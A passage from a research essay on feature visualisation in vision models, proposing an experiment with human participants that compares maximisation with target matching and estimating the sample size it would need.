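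The task was also easier with dictionary directions because a single direction can represent only part of what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to cats and vehicles, the chosen direction might represent only the cats, and participants could recognise that pattern easily while learning nothing about the vehicles. Colin and colleagues want to separate such patterns, so for their purpose this is a success. But someone who wants to understand the whole unit would need several of the ten directions, and the experiment doesn't measure how well people can combine them.

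Colin and colleagues also say that their control for class labels only partly worked. They learned each dictionary from the photographs that most activated a single unit, and suggest that future experiments test directions learned from a full layer's activations.

### An experiment that varies only the objective

No published study with human participants appears to compare maximisation with target matching while keeping the image source and basis the same. Görgün's comparison of VITAL with maximisation comes closest. Both methods synthesise images for the same units, but VITAL matches the statistics of reference photographs instead of a point along the unit's axis.

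A direct comparison could retrieve all its images from one collection of patches and use the same directions throughout. Participants would see eight patches for each direction, chosen in one of three ways:

- **Maximisation:** the eight patches with the highest values along the direction.
- **Matching:** the eight patches nearest to a target at the highest observed value.
- **Control:** eight patches with the same values along the direction as the matched ones, but otherwise chosen at random.

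The control is necessary because matched patches usually have both less off-axis activation and lower values along the direction. If people learn more from the matched patches than from the control patches, the lower off-axis activation must be the reason.

The directions should include units and principal components from the same layer, with high, medium and low variance. The researchers would also have to fix the baseline and the scale of the units in advance.

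Participants would then see pairs of new patches and choose the one with the higher value along the direction. Some pairs would be drawn at random from those whose values differ by at least a minimum amount. A test using only top patches would favour maximisation, and one using only patches with little off-axis activation would favour matching.

Other pairs would test isolation directly. For each direction, the researchers would find the other direction that is most unusually active in the top 1% of patches. In the invented layer from earlier, the two directions would be stripes and grass. One patch in the pair, like the awning, would have a high value for stripes and an ordinary value for grass, and the other, like the lawn, would have the reverse. Participants who mistook grass for the cause would choose the lawn. If many did so, accuracy would fall below the 50% expected from guessing,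 which would distinguish a wrong theory from no theory.

Higher accuracy on the isolation pairs, with no loss on the random pairs, would favour matching. The case would be strong if matched patches also did better than the control patches. If they did only as well as the control patches, the benefit would come from showing weaker responses, and there would be simpler ways to get it than minimising the distance to a full target vector.

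The results would favour maximisation if participants who saw its patches were more accurate on the random pairs and no less accurate on the isolation pairs. Polysemantic units would be especially informative, because participants who had seen only cats might reject a car that activates the unit strongly, while those who had seen the top patches would know to expect vehicles.

The earlier variance calculation suggests that matching helps with leading components but not with low-variance units. The experiment should therefore report results separately for each group of directions, because opposite effects could cancel out in an overall average.

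Such a study would need more participants than most of those above. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, the margin of 4 points for synthesised images implies a standard error of 2 points. With 50 participants, that corresponds to a variance between participants of about $2^2 \times 50 = 200$. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of participants per condition is roughly

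$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 200}{5^2} \approx 125.$$

More trials per person would reduce this number. A tie would be evidence that the objective matters little only if the confidence interval were narrow enough to rule out a practically important difference.

A smaller experiment could reuse the task with ordered and shuffled rows. For each unit and component, researchers would build one row from the patches nearest to the full target vectors and another from patches chosen only for having the right value along the direction. If units did about as well as components in the second kind of row, matching patches to the full vectors probably caused the units' poor result in 2025. If people found the second kind harder to put in order for both units and components, that would support Dey and colleagues' claim that controlling the other directions makes a single one easier to see.
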